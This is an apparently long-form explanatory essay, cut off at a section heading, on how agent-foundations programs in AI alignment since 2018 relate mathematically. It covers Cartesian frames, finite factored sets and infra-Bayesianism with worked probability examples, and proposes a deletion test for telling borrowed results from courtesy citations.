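# How agent theory programs in AI alignment have built on one another since 2018

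## The research programs, and what counts as building on another's result

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Most alignment researchers work on existing machine-learning systems. A much smaller number work on agent theory, which they often call agent foundations. They look for general definitions and theorems about what an agent is, what it can learn about a world that contains it, and where the boundary between it and the rest of the world lies. Since 2018 this work has split into several programs. A *program* is a line of research with its own basic definitions and a small group of people who extend it.

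A research program builds on another when it requires a definition or theorem from the other. We can tell whether it does only by reading the texts. The programs' founders mostly know one another, attend the same talks and post on the same forums, but that doesn't mean their mathematics is connected.

Several programs start from a common statement of the problem. In October 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began a series of essays called "Embedded Agency". In the first, *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), they asked how an agent can choose well when it is part of the world it is trying to change. Standard theory puts the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real agent has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than the world it has to model,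 can reason about and alter itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

The paper version followed a few months later. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe *Embedded Agency* as an informal survey of obstacles. It supplies problems but very little that anyone could use as a step in a proof. If two programs both cite it, they share a problem, but that alone does not show that one built on the other.

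### Who began what

Garrabrant's own next step, in 2020, was Cartesian frames. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he objects that ordinary models of agency take "agent" and "environment" as given and fix one way of dividing the world into variables. A frame consists only of the agent's options, the environment's options, and a rule for which possible world results from each pair. He wanted to derive from this what the agent can bring about, what it can take into account when choosing, and what comes before what. The theory leaves out utility and covers only what an agent could do, not what it will or should do.

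Finite factored sets followed in May 2021. The background is Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, which can sometimes recover the order of cause and effect from correlations. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out that Pearl starts from a list of variables somebody has already chosen, and that the results depend a good deal on that choice. For example, a doctor who has misidentified a symptom starts the analysis with the wrong variables. Garrabrant asked whether one could infer temporal order from only a finite set of outcomes and their probabilities, by considering every variable definable on that set.

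Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism. The index page for *Infra-Bayesianism* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, dates the first post to 26 August 2020. They asked what guarantees a learner can have when none of its hypotheses is exactly right. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives, and the usual guarantees assume that one hypothesis is exactly right. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that this assumption fails for an agent inside the world, because the world contains the agent and may contain things more complex than the agent.

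An infra-Bayesian learner tries to learn some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leaves the rest unspecified. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions, and the learner rates each policy by its worst result within the set. Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. By this rule, a ticket that pays one dollar on heads is worth 40 cents. The full theory needs something more general than such sets. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists probability distributions, credal sets and infradistributions in increasing order of generality. The problem overlaps with Demski and Garrabrant's, but the program has a separate origin, which Brittany Gelb, in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, traces to Kosoy's earlier research agenda on learning theory.

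John Wentworth, an independent researcher, came to the study of agency from biology and finance. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he recalls that biologists described the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but modeled it as a dynamical system with no goals or beliefs. He wanted a way to get from one description to the other. In April 2021, he laid out the natural abstractions program in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), which studies whether different minds that learn from the same world will arrive at the same concepts.

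He divides the hypothesis into three claims: the information about a system that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system; the concepts people use every day are summaries of this kind; and many different sorts of learner will find the same ones. In one of his examples, someone who knows how a resistor's voltage relates to its current doesn't need the positions of its molecules to predict its effect on a distant part of the circuit. The first two claims are empirical, and he hoped to prove theorems for the third.

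Wentworth's second program, selection theorems, dates from September of the same year. A selection theorem is a result about which structures to expect in systems that evolution, training or a market has selected for performing well. Wentworth (2021) opens *Selection Theorems* by asking for an agent's "type signature", a programming term for what kind of object something is. This includes which data structures could represent the agent's goals and its model of the world, how these parts connect, and how they correspond to the underlying neurons or circuits.

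Coherence theorems, the standard example, show that if no other strategy beats an agent's strategy across the board, the agent behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Wentworth thinks they fall short, partly because of markets. He explained on the AXRP podcast that nobody can pump money out of an ideal financial market, yet such a market has no single utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on which of its traders grew rich earlier. Others have since joined this program. The Dovetail research group, for example, lists among its results in *Our Writings* a version of the Good Regulator Theorem, an older result on when a controller must contain a model of what it controls.

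The youngest of these programs began in July 2022, when Andrew Critch started a series of posts on boundaries. In his work, a boundary is the part of a living system that approximately screens off its interior from its environment, as a membrane does for a cell. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) calls the boundary "a key missing concept from utility theory". A utility function describes what an agent prefers, but not where the agent ends. Critch wanted to include boundaries in the theory of how agents deal with one another.

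### Variables, products and bits

The technical term "screens off" recurs in nearly all of these programs. An example with four cards, numbered 0 to 3, can explain most of the vocabulary behind it. Someone draws one card, each with probability 1/4, so the set of possible worlds is $S = \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$.

A *partition* of $S$ divides it into non-empty parts, with each card in exactly one part. The partition $\{\{0,1\},\{2,3\}\}$ separates small cards from large ones, and $\{\{0,2\},\{1,3\}\}$ separates even from odd. In the talk that introduced factored sets, transcribed in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant suggests thinking of a partition as a question about a hidden element of the set, with one part for each possible answer.

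A *random variable* is a function that assigns a value to every possible world in a set whose worlds have probabilities. Size and parity are random variables on the cards. Each yields a partition, in which two worlds are in the same part when the function gives them the same value. Two functions with the same partition carry the same information under different labels, so some of these papers switch between "variable" and "partition" without comment.

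The *product* of two sets, $A \times B$, is the set of all pairs with one member from each. The product of {small, large} and {even, odd} has four pairs, and each pair picks out exactly one card. For example, small and even is 0, and small and odd is 1. The set of cards can therefore be treated as a product. Most pairs of partitions do not match the cards one to one like this. If we sort the cards by small or large and by zero or non-zero, no card is both large and zero, and two cards are large and non-zero.

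*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is. In bits, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x).$$

The card has 2 bits of entropy, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. Size and parity have 1 bit each. The answer to "is it zero?" has only 0.81 bits, because it is usually no. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows another variable $Z$.

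*Conditional mutual information* is the further drop in uncertainty about $X$ when that person also learns $Y$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z).$$

Without the $Z$ it is ordinary mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. Both quantities are symmetric in $X$ and $Y$ and are never negative.

Two thermometers make a better example here than cards. A room is hot or cold with equal probability, and each thermometer gives the wrong reading one time in ten, independently of the other. The readings agree 82% of the time, and from that figure the mutual information between them comes to 0.32 bits. Now suppose someone knows whether the room is hot. The second reading is then no help at all in guessing the first, and the conditional mutual information is 0. This is *conditional independence*: for every value $z$ that can occur,

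$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z).$$

*Screening off* is the same relation with the attention on $Z$. The temperature of the room screens off one thermometer from the other.

Conditional mutual information is rarely exactly zero outside textbook examples, so several of the theorems in this literature allow an error. Suppose the true temperature is replaced by a written note of it that is wrong one time in a hundred. Given the note, the mutual information between the two thermometer readings is about 0.003 bits. The note therefore screens off the thermometers from each other approximately, with an error of 0.003 bits.

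Extra knowledge can also make independent variables dependent. For the cards, size and parity are independent, because knowing that a card is small leaves even and odd equally likely. But if we know that the card is one of the outer pair, 0 or 3, then small implies even and large implies odd. Conditioning on whether the card is outer or inner raises the mutual information between size and parity from 0 to 1 bit. This effect is easy to overlook, and definitions that have to work under conditioning must allow for it.

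A *Markov blanket* is a variable or set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Suppose five people in a row pass a whispered word from left to right, each sometimes mishearing. If the system is the third person, then the second and fourth together are a Markov blanket. Once we know what those two heard, the third person's word gives no further information about what the first or fifth heard. The same row has other blankets. For example, the third person alone screens off the first two from the last two. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer one of these divisions over the other, so a theory that identifies agents by their blankets needs some further reason to choose one.

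### Five kinds of link

A link between two programs requires something specific to one of them. Textbook material doesn't count because all the programs can draw on it, so two papers aren't linked just because both use conditional mutual information.

Suppose two researchers, Ito and Brandt, work in different programs. Ito has proved a lemma that if $Z$ screens off $X$ from $Y$, then $Z$ has at least $I(X;Y)$ bits of entropy. This is because all the information $Y$ gives about $X$ comes through $Z$, and $Z$ cannot carry more bits than its entropy. Brandt is designing a robot whose memory must screen off everything it has seen from everything it will see. Brandt calculates that past and future share 5 bits of information, cites Ito's lemma, and concludes that the memory needs at least $2^5 = 32$ states, since fewer states could not hold 5 bits.

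A text builds on a reference if deleting the reference, along with whatever it supplied, would change a definition, proof or claim in the text. Here, without the lemma, nothing connects the 5 bits to the 32 states. Brandt therefore has a *borrowed result*, meaning a definition or theorem from one program on which a definition, proof or design in another depends. Definitions can be borrowed too. If Brandt defines a memory as "a summary in Ito's sense that the robot can compute", deleting the reference to Ito leaves "summary" undefined.

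Suppose Brandt had instead argued for the 32 states in some other way, and had only remarked in the introduction that Ito also works on summaries. That remark would be a *courtesy reference*, a mention of other work that could be removed without changing any definition, proof or claim in the citing text. Courtesy references are useful because they help readers find other work, but two programs can cite each other this way many times without either using any of the other's mathematics.

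A *comparison* falls between the two. Suppose Brandt writes that Ito's summaries resemble robot memories, except that a summary may depend on the future and a memory may not. Deleting this sentence would remove a claim about how the formalisms differ, so it is more than a courtesy. But every definition and proof about robots would be unaffected, because Brandt describes Ito's formalism without using it.

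A *correction* is an objection from one program that makes an author in another withdraw or change a claim. Suppose Brandt's draft asserts that 32 states are always enough. Ito objects that the lemma gives only a minimum and that some systems need more, and Brandt drops the assertion. Deletion works differently here, because without the objection the false claim would still be there. Establishing a correction requires the claim before and after the change, and some sign that the objection caused it. An objection that the author rejects or ignores is criticism, not correction, even if it is sound.

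The most demanding link is a *translation theorem*, a proof that turns the objects of one program into those of another, with stated conditions and error. For example, Brandt might prove that any memory which screens off past from future to within $\varepsilon$ bits is also one of Ito's summaries, with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$. Everything Ito has proved about summaries with that much error would then hold for Brandt's memories too. The converse, that Ito's summaries are also Brandt's memories, would need its own proof and probably an extra assumption, such as that the robot can compute the summary from what it has already seen.

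The deletion test has a fairly large blind spot. It detects whether a paper's written argument depends on an earlier result, but not whether that result influenced the author, which is often impossible to establish afterward. If Brandt reads Ito's lemma, finds a different proof and credits Ito in half a sentence, the test classes the credit as courtesy, even though Brandt would never have thought of the result alone.

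### Why the record is hard to read

Much of this research consists of forum posts, which rarely end with a list of references. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* presents its mathematical foundations as a series of links to John Wentworth's earlier posts, with a short description of each. Sometimes there was no write-up to link to. In the same post, a progress report six months into the project, Wentworth warned readers that he had not yet written a good explanation of some of the technical material.

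Posts also change after publication. According to MIRI's page for *Embedded Agency* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version in August 2020, so the essays may now contain sentences that someone writing in 2019 could not have seen. Diffractor and Vanessa wrote that their sequence superseded all the earlier posts on the subject, and the sequence itself now carries a notice that warns of obsolete notation and directs beginners to Gelb's introduction. Even within the same program, an idea borrowed from an older text may therefore be hard to recognise in newer notation.

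Researchers in these programs also exchange ideas in conversation. The audience asked questions during Garrabrant's talk in May 2021, and Critch, a year before his first post on boundaries, pressed him on the sense in which factorizations are dual to partitions. The forum's version of *Finite Factored Sets* adds excerpts from the accompanying text chat, where Ramana Kumar mentions that he has been formalising the results in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, as he had already done for Cartesian frames. This exchange survives because somebody transcribed it. Kosoy and Appel held a group reading of their sequence on a Discord server, and whatever the participants worked out there is much harder to trace.

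Some people also work in two programs at once. Wentworth founded both natural abstractions and selection theorems. He told AXRP that he regards abstraction, which concerns the structure of the world, as distinct from the internal structure of selected systems, but he hopes to prove that this internal structure comes to reflect the world's. Garrabrant helped write "Embedded Agency" before he began Cartesian frames and factored sets. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, names Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth. Its list of outputs includes both condensation (Eisenstat's theory of concepts) and a paper on factored space models that he wrote with Garrabrant and others. The workable way to decide whether a theorem in such a paper is borrowed or homegrown is to check which program's definitions it needs, regardless of who wrote it.

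A missing citation therefore shows only that the author did not need the other work in that text, or needed it and gave no credit. It is not evidence that the author had never come across the work. Critch, for example, had questioned Garrabrant about factorizations in front of an audience, so a missing citation in Critch's own work could not show that he did not know about them.

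## From Cartesian frames to finite factored sets, 2020 to 2021

Scott Garrabrant finished Cartesian frames in late 2020 and presented finite factored sets in May 2021. Because the two programs have the same author and much the same aim, they should be more likely to share their mathematics than any other two in this literature.

### Cartesian frames

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over $W$ is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$. Here $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's options, and $\cdot$ is a function that takes each pair $(a, e)$ to a world $a \cdot e$ in $W$. We can write a small frame as a matrix, with one row for each option of the agent and one column for each option of the environment. Garrabrant's example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* is an agent that either carries an umbrella ($u$) or doesn't ($n$), in an environment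 that is either rainy ($r$) or sunny ($s$):

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

An agent can *ensure* a set of worlds if at least one row is entirely inside the set, and *prevent* it if at least one row is entirely outside. It *controls* the set if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because row $u$ is inside $\{ur, us\}$ and row $n$ is outside it. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

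Observation is harder to define, because a frame has no sensors. Garrabrant's solution is to say that an agent observes whatever it can make its choices depend on. More exactly, an agent observes a set $T$ of worlds if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option that gives the same world as $a_0$ whenever the result is in $T$ and the same world as $a_1$ whenever it isn't. The agent above does not observe rain. "Umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would be a row with entries $ur$ and $ns$, and the matrix has no such row. We can let the agent look outside first by adding that row and its opposite:

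$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ \text{umbrella only if rain} & ur & ns \\ \text{umbrella only if sun} & nr & us \end{array}$$

Now any two rows have the combination they need, so the agent observes rain.

These definitions also cover agents that might never exist. Suppose we add a third column for a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born, so that every entry in the column is the same world $m$. The agent then controls nothing, because every row contains $m$. It can still ensure $\{ur, us, m\}$; that is, it can make sure it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor.

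Garrabrant's first substantial result is that an agent can't control what it observes, provided that the environment has at least one option. Suppose the agent observes $T$, and some column has an entry outside $T$ in row $a_0$ and an entry inside $T$ in row $a_1$. The agent must then have an option that matches $a_0$ in every column where the option's own entry is in $T$, and matches $a_1$ in every other column. If its entry in this column is in $T$, it must equal the entry for $a_0$, which is outside $T$, and if its entry is outside $T$, it must equal the entry for $a_1$, which is inside. Both are impossible, so every column lies entirely inside $T$ or entirely outside it. But control of $T$ requires one row entirely inside $T$ and another entirely outside it, which would give every column entries of both kinds.

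One odd consequence is that an agent with only one option observes everything, since it has no choices to combine, while an agent that can pick any world observes nothing of interest. "Observes" therefore describes an agent's options rather than what it has seen.

To compare frames, Garrabrant uses *morphisms*. A morphism from $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ to $D = (B, F, \star)$ is a function $g$ from $A$ to $B$ together with a function $h$ from $F$ back to $E$, such that

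$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. In other words, $g$ translates the options of $C$'s agent into options of $D$'s agent, $h$ translates $D$'s environments into $C$'s, and either route leads to the same world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, in rain, cloud or sun, and who then discovers a third road through the countryside. There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame, which matches each old road and each kind of weather to itself.

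The two-road driver is also a *subagent* of the three-road driver. Garrabrant gives a short definition, which he admits is opaque, in the 2021 AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. Let $\bot$ be the frame in which the agent picks a world and the environment has a single option. Then $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if every morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ factors through $D$, meaning that it consists of a morphism from $C$ to $D$ followed by one from $D$ to $\bot$. A morphism from $C$ to $\bot$ amounts to a choice of one column of $C$. So whatever environment $C$'s agent faces, we must be able to redescribe its choice there as a choice by $D$'s agent in one of $D$'s environments. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea to a sales department inside a corporation, and to a person who has fewer options after making a commitment.

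Garrabrant points out that Cartesian frames are the same objects that mathematicians already called Chu spaces. He renamed them because he interprets them as models of agency.

### Finite factored sets

Every Cartesian frame has one built-in product, $A \times E$. A factored set can have any number of factors, and nobody has to label one of them the agent.

A *factorization* of a finite set $S$ is a set $B$ of nontrivial partitions of $S$ (a trivial partition has only one part) such that, whenever we choose one part from each partition in $B$, exactly one element of $S$ lies in all the chosen parts. The partitions in $B$ are the *factors*, and the pair $F = (S, B)$ is a *finite factored set*. If we think of partitions as questions, a factorization is a set of questions for which every combination of answers describes exactly one element.

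The four cards numbered 0 to 3 have exactly four factorizations. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4, so there is either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. The single factor asks which card it is. With two factors, each part must contain two cards, and there are three ways to split the cards into pairs: by size, by parity, and by whether the card is outer (0 or 3) or inner (1 or 2). Any two of these questions identify the card. The factorizations are therefore:

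- which card it is
- size and parity
- size and outer-or-inner
- parity and outer-or-inner

A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, but a set of six has 61 and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't include these counts, and added them in April 2021.

The *history* of a partition $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose answers determine the answer to $X$. Suppose we factor the cards by size and parity. The history of size is just {size}, and the history of parity is {parity}. We need both to work out whether a card is outer or inner, so the history of that question is {size, parity}. Two definitions follow:

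$$X \perp Y \ \text{ if } \ h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing, \qquad X \le Y \ \text{ if } \ h(X) \subseteq h(Y).$$

The first relation is *orthogonality*, which a 2024 reformulation renamed structural independence. The second is *time*. $X$ is before $Y$ if $Y$'s history includes all of $X$'s, and strictly before if $Y$'s history also includes something else. With these factors, size and parity are orthogonal, and both are strictly before outer-or-inner. But if we had factored the cards by size and outer-or-inner, parity would have come last. The order of events thus depends on the factorization, and Garrabrant later came to doubt that there is a single true one.

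Garrabrant defends calling this relation time with a proof that $X$ is before $Y$ exactly when everything orthogonal to $Y$ is also orthogonal to $X$. MIRI's slides give a more intuitive example from the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. If the factors are the cells of the starting grid, the history of a later cell is the square of starting cells that could have affected it. One cell is then strictly before another exactly when it is at an earlier step and close enough to influence the other by the later step.

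Histories are harder to define once we have some evidence. If we learn that the card is outer, it must be 0 or 3. We can then work out whether it is small or large from either size or parity alone, so there is no single smallest set of factors. Garrabrant therefore adds a second condition. For any two elements that fit the evidence, combining the first element's values on the factors in the history with the second element's values on all the other factors must give an element that also fits the evidence. Combining the size of 0 with the parity of 3 gives a small odd card, which is 1, and 1 isn't outer. So {size} fails, {parity} fails for the same reason, and the history of size given that the card is outer is {size, parity}.

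Evidence can also shrink a history. Given that the card is small, the history of outer-or-inner is only {parity}. Two partitions $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given a third partition $Z$ if, whichever answer to $Z$ we learn, their histories share no factor. Size and parity are orthogonal when we know nothing about the card, but not once we learn whether it is outer or inner.

### From probabilities to time

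So far probability hasn't come into it. A probability distribution on a factored set must make the factors independent, so that

$$P(s) = \prod_{b \in B} P([s]_b),$$

where $[s]_b$ is the part of factor $b$ that contains $s$. The *fundamental theorem of finite factored sets* connects the two sides of the theory: $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ if and only if they are conditionally independent given $Z$ in *every* probability distribution on the factored set. To prove it, Garrabrant treats the probabilities of the parts as unknowns, which makes the probability of any event a polynomial. Independence in every distribution is then an identity between products of polynomials. By factoring the polynomials, he shows that the identity holds exactly when the histories don't overlap.

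The word "every" is important because two questions can be independent by coincidence without being orthogonal. Suppose again that the factors are size and parity, and that even cards have probability $q$. Size and outer-or-inner are not orthogonal, and they are dependent for most values of $q$. But if $q = 1/2$, a card is outer with probability $1/2$ whether it is small or large, so the two questions are independent. Anyone who infers orthogonality from a single set of data must assume there are no such coincidences. Pearl's method requires a similar assumption, usually called faithfulness.

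Garrabrant's main example infers time from two bits, $X$ and $Y$. Suppose $X$ is a bit sent down a noisy line and $Y$ is the bit received. The sent bit is 1 in 30% of cases, and the line flips one bit in five. An analyst who doesn't know which bit was sent sees only these frequencies:

| | $Y=0$ | $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X=0$ | 56% | 14% |
| $X=1$ | 6% | 24% |

Let $V$ be $X$ xor $Y$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The bits differ 20% of the time whether $X$ is 0 or 1, so $X$ and $V$ are independent. $Y$ and $V$ are dependent, because the bits differ about 10% of the time when $Y$ is 0 and about 37% when $Y$ is 1.

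Now take any factored set that fits the data, and assume that the independence of $X$ and $V$ reflects orthogonality. Then:

1. $h(X)$ and $h(V)$ share no factor. $h(V)$ isn't empty, because $V$ isn't constant.
2. $Y$ and $V$ together determine $X$, so every factor in $h(X)$ is in $h(Y)$ or $h(V)$. None is in $h(V)$, so they are all in $h(Y)$.
3. $X$ and $Y$ together determine $V$, so by the same reasoning every factor in $h(V)$ is in $h(Y)$.
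4. $h(Y)$ therefore contains all of $h(X)$ and also at least one factor from $h(V)$ that isn't in $h(X)$.

So $X$ is strictly before $Y$. The proof allows for hidden factors, which makes the conclusion quite strong. Garrabrant also gives an example with a third bit $Z$, which we can picture as the output of a relay that forwards $Y$ but adds its own errors. If $Y$ screens off $Z$ from both $X$ and $V$, and a few dependencies hold, then $X$ is before $Y$ and $Y$ is before $Z$.

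The argument breaks down if the sent bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In that case $Y$ is also independent of $V$, and the same four steps would imply that each bit comes strictly before the other. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter, treats this case as an accident of the probability being exactly 0.5. But fair bits are common in practice, and Garrabrant considers the problem a serious obstacle to one of his intended uses, inferring causal order among logical statements. He concedes that the theory has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely elements, such as the possible results of a fair draw from four cards.

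Other limits concern the theory's scope. Garrabrant doesn't know whether an algorithm could always decide if a given order in time follows from a given list of orthogonality facts. Infinite sets also cause problems. In an infinite sequence of coin flips, no single flip affects whether heads comes up only finitely often. On one natural extension of the definition, the question of whether it does therefore has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself.

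### How the approach differs from Pearl's

Pearl represents a situation as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Given only $X$ and $Y$ from the noisy line, his method can establish that they are dependent, but not whether $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$, or something else causes both. Garrabrant gets further because he also considers $V$, which was not one of the given variables. Adding $V$ to the variables in Pearl's method wouldn't help much, because $X$ and $Y$ determine it completely, and the part of Pearl's theory that infers causes from observation alone doesn't work well with variables that determine one another.

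Factors also differ from the nodes in Pearl's graphs. In Rohin Shah's example, a graph in which rain causes a wet sidewalk has two dependent nodes. The corresponding factored set has three independent factors: whether it rained, whether the sidewalk gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't. "Is the sidewalk wet?" is then a partition that we compute from the factors.

A philosophical difference underlies the technical ones, and Garrabrant told AXRP that it is closer to his real disagreement with Pearl. He holds a view he calls "variable non-realism", in which a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. If $X'$ is an exact copy of $X$, it makes no sense on this view to ask which of them $Y$ depends on, whereas in a graph the arrow to $Y$ has to start at one or the other.

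This matters for agents because they act on predictions of what their actions will do. A Go player imagines how the game will go after a move, plays the move, and then the game goes that way. Representing the imagined and actual games by one variable creates a loop in which the outcome causes the move that causes the outcome. Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a coarser version of the outcome. In a factored set, a coarser partition is never later than a finer one, so the prediction can come before the move and the full outcome after it.

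Garrabrant also applies the theory to the choice of concepts. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he imagines a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Someone could describe it with the artificial concept "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. Grue is the xor of number and color, so unless the probabilities are exactly even, by the noisy-line argument, number and color come before grue. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that number and color are the more basic concepts.

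### What factored sets took from frames

Garrabrant discusses Cartesian frames in the final part of the paper, on applications and future work, which he warns is much more speculative than the rest. He claims there that factored sets capture many of the benefits of frames, and that they give a meaningful notion of time, which frames mostly failed to do. He doesn't use frames in the definitions of history, orthogonality and time, in the fundamental theorem, or in either of the worked inferences.

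He supports this with a correspondence. A factored set with two factors, together with a function $f$ that sends each of its elements to a world in $W$, is in effect a Cartesian frame. One factor supplies the agent's options, the other supplies the environment's, and $f$ serves as the evaluation map. In the other direction, we can turn a frame into a factored set by letting $S = A \times E$ and $f(a, e) = a \cdot e$. The factored set doesn't record which factor is the agent. Garrabrant says this is the only difference, but factors also can't be trivial, so a frame whose agent has only one option, such as the powerless bystander, has no two-factor version.

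This is close to a translation theorem for the frames themselves, though Garrabrant states it in a sentence without proof. It doesn't carry over the theory built on frames, as his new definition of observation shows. In a factored set, an agent observes the weather if its overall choice is orthogonal to the weather and splits into a plan for rain and a plan for sun. When either kind of weather occurs, the plan for the other must be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about.

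The agent with four umbrella policies observes rain under the original definition. If we convert its frame into a factored set with two factors, policy and weather, the agent no longer observes rain under the new definition. Its policy is a single factor, so any plan for rain that isn't constant has that factor as its history. On a sunny day, whether the agent has an umbrella depends on the same factor, so the rain plan and the outcome aren't orthogonal. To restore the result, we have to split the policy into two factors, one for the rain plan and one for the sun plan. The old definition required only the frame's matrix, but the new one requires a finer factorization than the conversion provides.

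The definition of a subagent also changed in the move to factored sets. Garrabrant told AXRP that he would call $C$ a subagent of $D$ if $D$ screens off $C$ from the world. For example, a team might argue internally but affect the world only through its official output. This condition stays the same if we swap $C$ with the world, but the original definition does not, and Garrabrant conceded that something may have been lost. He also said he hoped to bring over much of the rest of the theory of frames.

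The interview gives the clearest evidence of what did carry over. Garrabrant said he was dissatisfied at the end of his work on frames because the function from $A \times E$ to $W$ was still basic, and he thought it should be derived. In particular, he wanted to know what it meant for $A \times E$ to be a product, so that one could change the agent's choice without changing the environment's. This question led him to orthogonality.

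Factored sets therefore have the same author as Cartesian frames and take a motivation from them, but no definitions or theorems. The 2021 paper compares the two, but its mathematics does not depend on frames. The MIRI slides for Garrabrant's talk list a "Cartesian Frames Successor" among the topics for future work, so he did not yet consider the replacement finished. Rohin Shah likewise observed that the theory had yet to be applied to embedded agency, its original motivation.

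### Who else used them by 2022

Work on frames continued alongside factored sets. The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues dates from September 2021, the same month as the paper on factored sets, and presents part of the theory to philosophers. They connect it to a question raised by the statistician Leonard Savage about what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still best in a more detailed one. Frames make the relation between the two descriptions precise. Given a function from detailed worlds to simplified ones, applying it to every entry of the matrix gives a frame over the simplified worlds. This is a new use for the definitions, but it comes from inside the program, since Garrabrant is the first author.

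Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to frames from a different problem. He had developed "generalised models" to study what should happen to our categories when the model behind them breaks down, which he calls model splintering. His slides *“Generalised” models* illustrate this with the sequence of physical theories from Aristotle to quantum mechanics, and with a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were badly underdefined. His later posts redescribe Cartesian frames in terms of generalised models, which requires Garrabrant's definition of a frame but not his theorems about frames, such as the one on control and observation. The problem of splintering did not come from work on frames.

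The world models in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* extend partially observable Markov decision processes, a textbook model in which an agent receives incomplete observations of a changing state and chooses actions. The paper assumes a boundary between agent and environment and compares the safety of agents that reason about the consequences of their actions with that of agents that reason in other ways. Garrabrant designed Cartesian frames to avoid taking observations and actions as basic, so the two formalisms start from nearly opposite choices. Their clearest link is the word "Cartesian", which both use for the separation of an agent from its environment.

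Ramana Kumar formalised results from both Cartesian frames and finite factored sets in HOL. His computer-checked proofs depend on Garrabrant's definitions, so his work builds directly on Garrabrant's. But its purpose is to verify the theorems, and it doesn't connect them to another program.

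## Infra-Bayesianism and its links to other programs, 2020 to 2026

Garrabrant's frames and factored sets describe what an agent could do and the order of events, but not how an agent learns, which is where Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel started. Their program has grown mostly by extending its own definitions and those of academic learning theory.

### Learning when no hypothesis is true

The usual Bayesian guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use a two-player game to explain why this assumption is hard to satisfy. Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. Alice looks for a strategy that does well against everything in $H$. That strategy may lie outside $H$, in which case none of Bob's hypotheses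 describes how Alice plays. Finding a natural class that contains such strategies for its own members is known as the grain of truth problem, and it is still open in general.

The standard alternative is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak object that this guarantee is often impossible to achieve. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over many steps, achieving it usually takes far too much data.

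Infra-Bayesianism keeps the assumption that some hypothesis is true but allows hypotheses to be incomplete. In its simplest version a hypothesis is a *credal set* $\Psi$, a non-empty closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent values a payoff $f$ by its worst expectation in the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

This rule is why a ticket paying 1 on heads was worth 0.4 when the coin's chance of heads was between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent choosing between the ticket and a sure 0.45 therefore takes the 0.45. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would value the ticket at 0.5 and choose it.

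A ticket on tails is also worth 0.4. Half a ticket on each side pays 0.5 however the coin lands, so the agent prefers that pair to 0.45, even though it values each half on its own at only 0.2. Worst-case values don't add up the way ordinary expectations do, because one bet can pay when the other loses.

### Why credal sets aren't enough

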